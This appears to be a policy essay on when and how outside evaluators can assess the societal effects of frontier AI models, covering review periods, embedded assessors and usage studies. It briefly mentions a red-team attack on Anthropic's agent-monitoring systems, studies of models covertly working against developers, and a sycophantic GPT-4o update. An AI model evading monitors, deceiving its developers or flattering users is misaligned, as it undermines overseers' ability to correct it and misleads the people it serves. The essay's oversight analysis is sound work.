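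The requirement about advanced abilities is the main obstacle. Kirk and colleagues found that people became attached to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that was not at the frontier when they published. A developer could reasonably argue that the risk comes from a warm manner and daily use, both of which much weaker models can offer. The same argument applies to bias and energy use. The code's drafters called this requirement the core of the legal definition in a statement among the *AI Act Documents* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, and explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

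A developer could still decide that a new model raises a societal risk in a way that older ones don't, for example because it is much better at persuading people over months of conversation. The full process would then apply, with outside evaluators and a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The code lets developers use other criteria where capability levels don't suit a risk, so a limit on the increase in users' dependence could qualify. Since the time allowed must suit the evaluation method, evaluators could ask for more than 20 business days to run a trial with volunteers.

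The code leaves room for a serious societal impact assessment but doesn't guarantee one. Developers decide which additional risks to include, and each one creates more work and another possible reason to delay a launch. The AI Office could change this by stating that it expects assessments of public mental health, for example, because developers have to take such information into account when they list risks.

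### Ceilings and refusals

A minimum review period can easily become the most time any evaluator gets. A company that has given an evaluator 20 business days can cite the code to refuse a request for 30. METR's access to GPT-5, the only recent window known to reach 20 business days, lasted almost exactly that long. That access began on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code, so it is weak evidence that the code lengthened review periods, although earlier drafts had been circulating for months.

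Testing periods have often been much shorter since then. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and Apollo Research had three days to test it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, since three days could be adequate for a narrow test and other evaluators may have had longer. The code gives 20 days only as an example, so the Commission would have to show that a period was too short for a particular risk and method, which is harder than showing that it fell below a fixed minimum.

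A minimum review period does not help an evaluator who has no access to the model. Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026, and the institute could not require access because it depends on companies' agreement.

The EU code wouldn't have helped the institute either. It requires developers to use qualified independent evaluators and explain their choice, but it doesn't entitle any particular group to take part. A developer could turn down its most critical evaluator and choose a friendlier one with the same qualifications. Illinois's law also lets companies hire their own auditors. Giving a named public body the right to test each model would solve this problem, but the body would need enough staff to keep up with launches every few weeks.

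A longer minimum could also make refusals more common where access is voluntary. An evaluator who needs two days with a model is little burden to a company, but one entitled to 20 business days could delay a launch. A company with a fixed launch date might respond by inviting fewer evaluators, and the easiest to leave out would be those studying effects that no law requires the company to assess.

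## Assessing models on a schedule separate from launches

A minimum review period gives evaluators more time, but they still have to finish before a launch. Companies could instead let evaluators work on a schedule that doesn't depend on launches, starting during training and continuing while people use the product. Outsiders who now have continuing access to AI companies mostly study alignment and security. Evidence about societal effects comes mainly from data on how people use released models.

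### The launch as a deadline

Companies are in a hurry to launch models, and launches are already complicated. If staff have to finish a study before launch, their managers will press them to finish on time, even if the study gets worse. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help. A launch deadline also implies that the risks begin at launch, although the company's own staff may have used the model for weeks. Models that the company never releases would have no deadline.

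This argument is mainly about what safety information companies should disclose, but it applies at least as well to societal studies, whose slowest parts can't be sped up. If a law required a trial on emotional dependence before every launch, many companies would probably run the shortest trial it allowed, which could understate the effect.

Under the proposed alternative, companies would report every quarter, or within about a month of each launch. They would also have to report on any unreleased model they had used internally for a long time, if it was much more capable than their public ones. Some reports would come out after a model was in use, so people would have to rely on the previous model's results in the meantime. That is reasonable if progress is fairly steady and companies keep a margin of safety, with precautions strong enough for any model they are likely to train in the next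 six months. If progress became much faster, companies would have to report more often.

If reports came out quarterly, about 91 days apart, a model launched on a random day would wait 45 days on average for the next one. The well-prepared 35-day trial, started on launch day, would be ready for that report about 62% of the time (1 − 35/91) and otherwise would go into the following one. A 30-day deadline would always fall five days before the trial was finished. But if OpenAI launched a new top model every 76 days, its median pace, about one in six models would have a successor before its first quarterly report was due.

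One objection to this schedule is that a company has less reason to act once a model is out, because responding to a bad result then means taking something away from paying customers rather than delaying a launch. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that fault was obvious and embarrassing. A company could more easily ignore a report that its chatbot makes people slightly lonelier.

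The reply is therefore strongest for slow and disputed harms, which also most need a longer schedule. One solution is to require a company to publish its report on the current model, and say what it has done about any problems, before it can release the successor. Staff who left the report until the last minute would still have to rush, but they would have had about ten weeks to avoid that. A separate schedule is not a reason to postpone tests that take hours, such as a sycophancy benchmark, until after a launch.

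### Notice before and during training

Evaluators can also gain time by starting earlier. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before and during training as appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, builds on these commitments and suggests that companies announce when a large training run will start and end, how capable they expect the model to be, and who will evaluate it. Companies could also say how many weeks or months the evaluators will have, so that anyone could later check whether they had kept their word.

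Advance notice would let outside testers reserve staff for the right month. It would also give schools, universities and retraining services time to prepare, although schools couldn't predict much about how their pupils will use a model from its expected capability level.

Outsiders could estimate environmental impact better than any other societal effect at this stage, because Belfield's list includes the computing cluster's power source and the calculation doesn't require a checkpoint. For example, a cluster that draws 100 megawatts for 60 days uses 144,000 megawatt-hours. If the power comes from a modern gas plant, which emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the run would emit about 58,000 tonnes.

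Companies may object that rivals could use the dates to time their own launches. This is a serious concern, given how much companies seem to react to one another. Belfield answers that companies can give sensitive details only to their home governments, and that preparing the information takes little work because they already have it. But a school can't prepare using a date that only a government knows, so this compromise would lose much of the benefit for society.

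Outsiders have tested early versions of models for some time. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. On 22 September 2026, it went further and offered to let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company was talking to METR and Redwood Research but had named no partner and set no terms of access.

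The offer was for technical safety assessments. OpenAI wants outsiders to check its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says each claim in a safety case should be specific enough for evidence to test it. A claim that using a new model for four weeks doesn't make people more dependent would fit that format, but OpenAI's examples are about things like whether training rewards deception.

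### What carries over to the final model

An earlier checkpoint is useful for a societal study if later training is unlikely to change what the study measures. The table gives rough judgements based on which stage of development shapes each result.

| Study | What evaluators can do early | What they need the final version for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by language | Most of the testing | A short repeat |
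| Personal data the model has memorised | Search for examples | Whether the model still reveals them |
| Bias benchmark | Write and debug the questions | The scores |
| Job tasks the model can do | A first list | Skills added in post-training |
| Flattery and emotional reliance | Prepare the tests and scoring rules | All the results |
| Trial with volunteers | Design, ethical approval, finding participants | The weeks of use |

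Evaluators can check whether an early result still holds by repeating the test on a later checkpoint. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 Swahili questions correctly both times. The standard error of the difference is at most about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.8 percentage points, so the model's accuracy is unlikely to have changed by more than about 3.5 points. Repeating the test takes an afternoon and could save days of testing.

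No such shortcut exists for emotional effects. A developer can make a model warmer or colder late in post-training, or even through the system prompt, and Kirk and colleagues found that this changes how people respond to it. A month-long trial on an early checkpoint might therefore test a different personality from the one released. The results could still help forecast the effects of the final one.

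### Outsiders with continuing access

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company, usually at its offices, with access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the inspectors who work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. It recommends that assessors stay embedded continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Under the proposal, the company could redact sensitive information, but not findings it merely dislikes, and would publish a reply listing the recommendations it will adopt.

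The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved.

METR has also reviewed models on a schedule separate from launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 during those four weeks, but METR did not time the review around either launch. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including some they might never release.

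Longer arrangements began in the autumn. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's account. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally.

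| Assessor | People and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's own reports; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models |
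| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | What happens inside models during training | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Its team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can remove information such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

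OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it can send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and the requirement that assessors talk mainly to pre-approved staff. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Some caution at the start is understandable because there are no standards for such work yet, but this is clearly less than the "employee-like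 access" Sam Altman promised in September.

Payment can also weaken independence. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic is also using evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, and Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic has said that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

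None of the five arrangements in the table assigns anyone to assess societal effects. METR's remit at Anthropic might be broad enough to include some, but its embedded work so far has focused on misbehaving agents and the systems that monitor them. Charnock and colleagues limit their recommendations to risks from a company's internal use of AI, but say that embedded assessments should eventually cover more.

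A societal assessor would benefit from the same access. An assessor inside OpenAI in April 2025 could have heard the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update and asked why nobody was measuring sycophancy. Assessors would learn of such doubts most easily from staff, so restrictions on conversations and messages would matter at least as much as access to the model.

### Measuring use after release

Anthropic already studies how people use its released models with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains how the tool works:

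1. It draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each one and answers fixed questions, such as what task the user is working on.
3. The software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each.
4. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

Researchers see the descriptions and the numbers, but not the conversations. For a recent data release, Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users. In two weeks they identified no one, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

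The Anthropic Economic Index uses this method to track AI at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that for the first edition, Anthropic took about a million conversations from seven days and kept those about work. A month later, Anthropic repeated the analysis with a million conversations from the 11 days after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a company can describe how people are using a new model within weeks of its launch.

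Scheduled assessments can miss a new model for months. Anthropic's January 2026 release of the index used conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out four days later, so the index did not cover it until the next release, on 24 March, four months after the model's launch.

Usage data can show which tasks people bring to a model, how much they delegate, and how both change over time. But Insights covers only conversations. It can show that more people are asking Claude to translate contracts, but not whether anyone relied on the translations or whether a translator lost work. Each study also draws a new sample, so researchers can't track whether a person's dependence grows from month to month. Anthropic partly fills this gap by asking people directly, as in its study of nearly 81,000 users' hopes and fears about AI.

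The descriptions can mislead as well. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. The prompts that produce the descriptions also encourage Claude to identify harmful behaviour clearly, which can make minor issues sound serious. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and to treat the descriptions as interpretations.

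In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies with the tool, and each team received results from about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

- A Stanford University team found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction.
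- A University of Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. This doesn't show that warmth caused the good mood, since cheerful people may simply get warmer replies.
- METR is studying how much time Claude saves programmers. Its sample included conversations from before and after a model launch, so it can compare the two. Early results suggest that newer models save more time.

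Anthropic could review the studies for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the teams were free to publish results it disliked. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how people get around its safeguards, and published the rest for anyone to use. It also removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

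The project is probably the best existing example of outside societal research with a developer's own data, but it wasn't fast. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. By then it had released three new top models. Privacy reviews took time, and researchers couldn't keep rewording their questions as Anthropic's staff do. The samples also left out business customers and companies that build on Claude, so they are a poor guide to what employers are doing.

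### Making later evidence count

A finding published after a launch is only useful if somebody has to respond to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. That warning is about loss of control over AI, but it applies equally to a study of loneliness. Fixed reporting dates, thresholds agreed beforehand, and the power to change or withdraw a model would help, but they exist mainly for security and catastrophic risks.

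| Condition | Security and catastrophic risks | Societal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reporting dates | Yearly compliance audits in Illinois from 2028; quarterly reports proposed | Voluntary reports, such as the Economic Index, at varying intervals |
| Thresholds agreed beforehand | In companies' safety frameworks | None known for effects measured in real users |
| Power to change or withdraw a model | Companies, the European Commission and, in practice, the US government | Companies; the Commission if an effect counts as a systemic risk |

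A company that has to publish on fixed dates can't publish only when the news is good. Financial accounts are published on fixed dates, and Brundage (2026) lists them among the things that get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, which leaves the timing to the company. Anthropic originally planned to update its Economic Index every six months and has sometimes done so more often, but nobody could penalise it for stopping.

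Thresholds for usage data are feasible. Suppose a company agrees to act if the share of conversations that show emotional reliance rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. With 250,000 conversations in each sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02 percentage points, so a rise that large would almost never happen by chance, but it could easily result from a change in how the AI labels conversations. The company would have to label the old and new samples with the same model and the same questions, and let outsiders check the labels on public conversations. It would also need a trial to find out whether the rise was harmful.

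The power to act is the condition closest to being met. Companies can change a system prompt overnight, and OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop the deployment of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But withdrawing a model gets harder with time because users may grow attached to it, as in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. A company that acts on evidence of dependence may therefore first hurt the people it is trying to help. It could reduce that harm by making the model gradually less warm, or by fixing the problem in the successor that most users will receive within a few months anyway.
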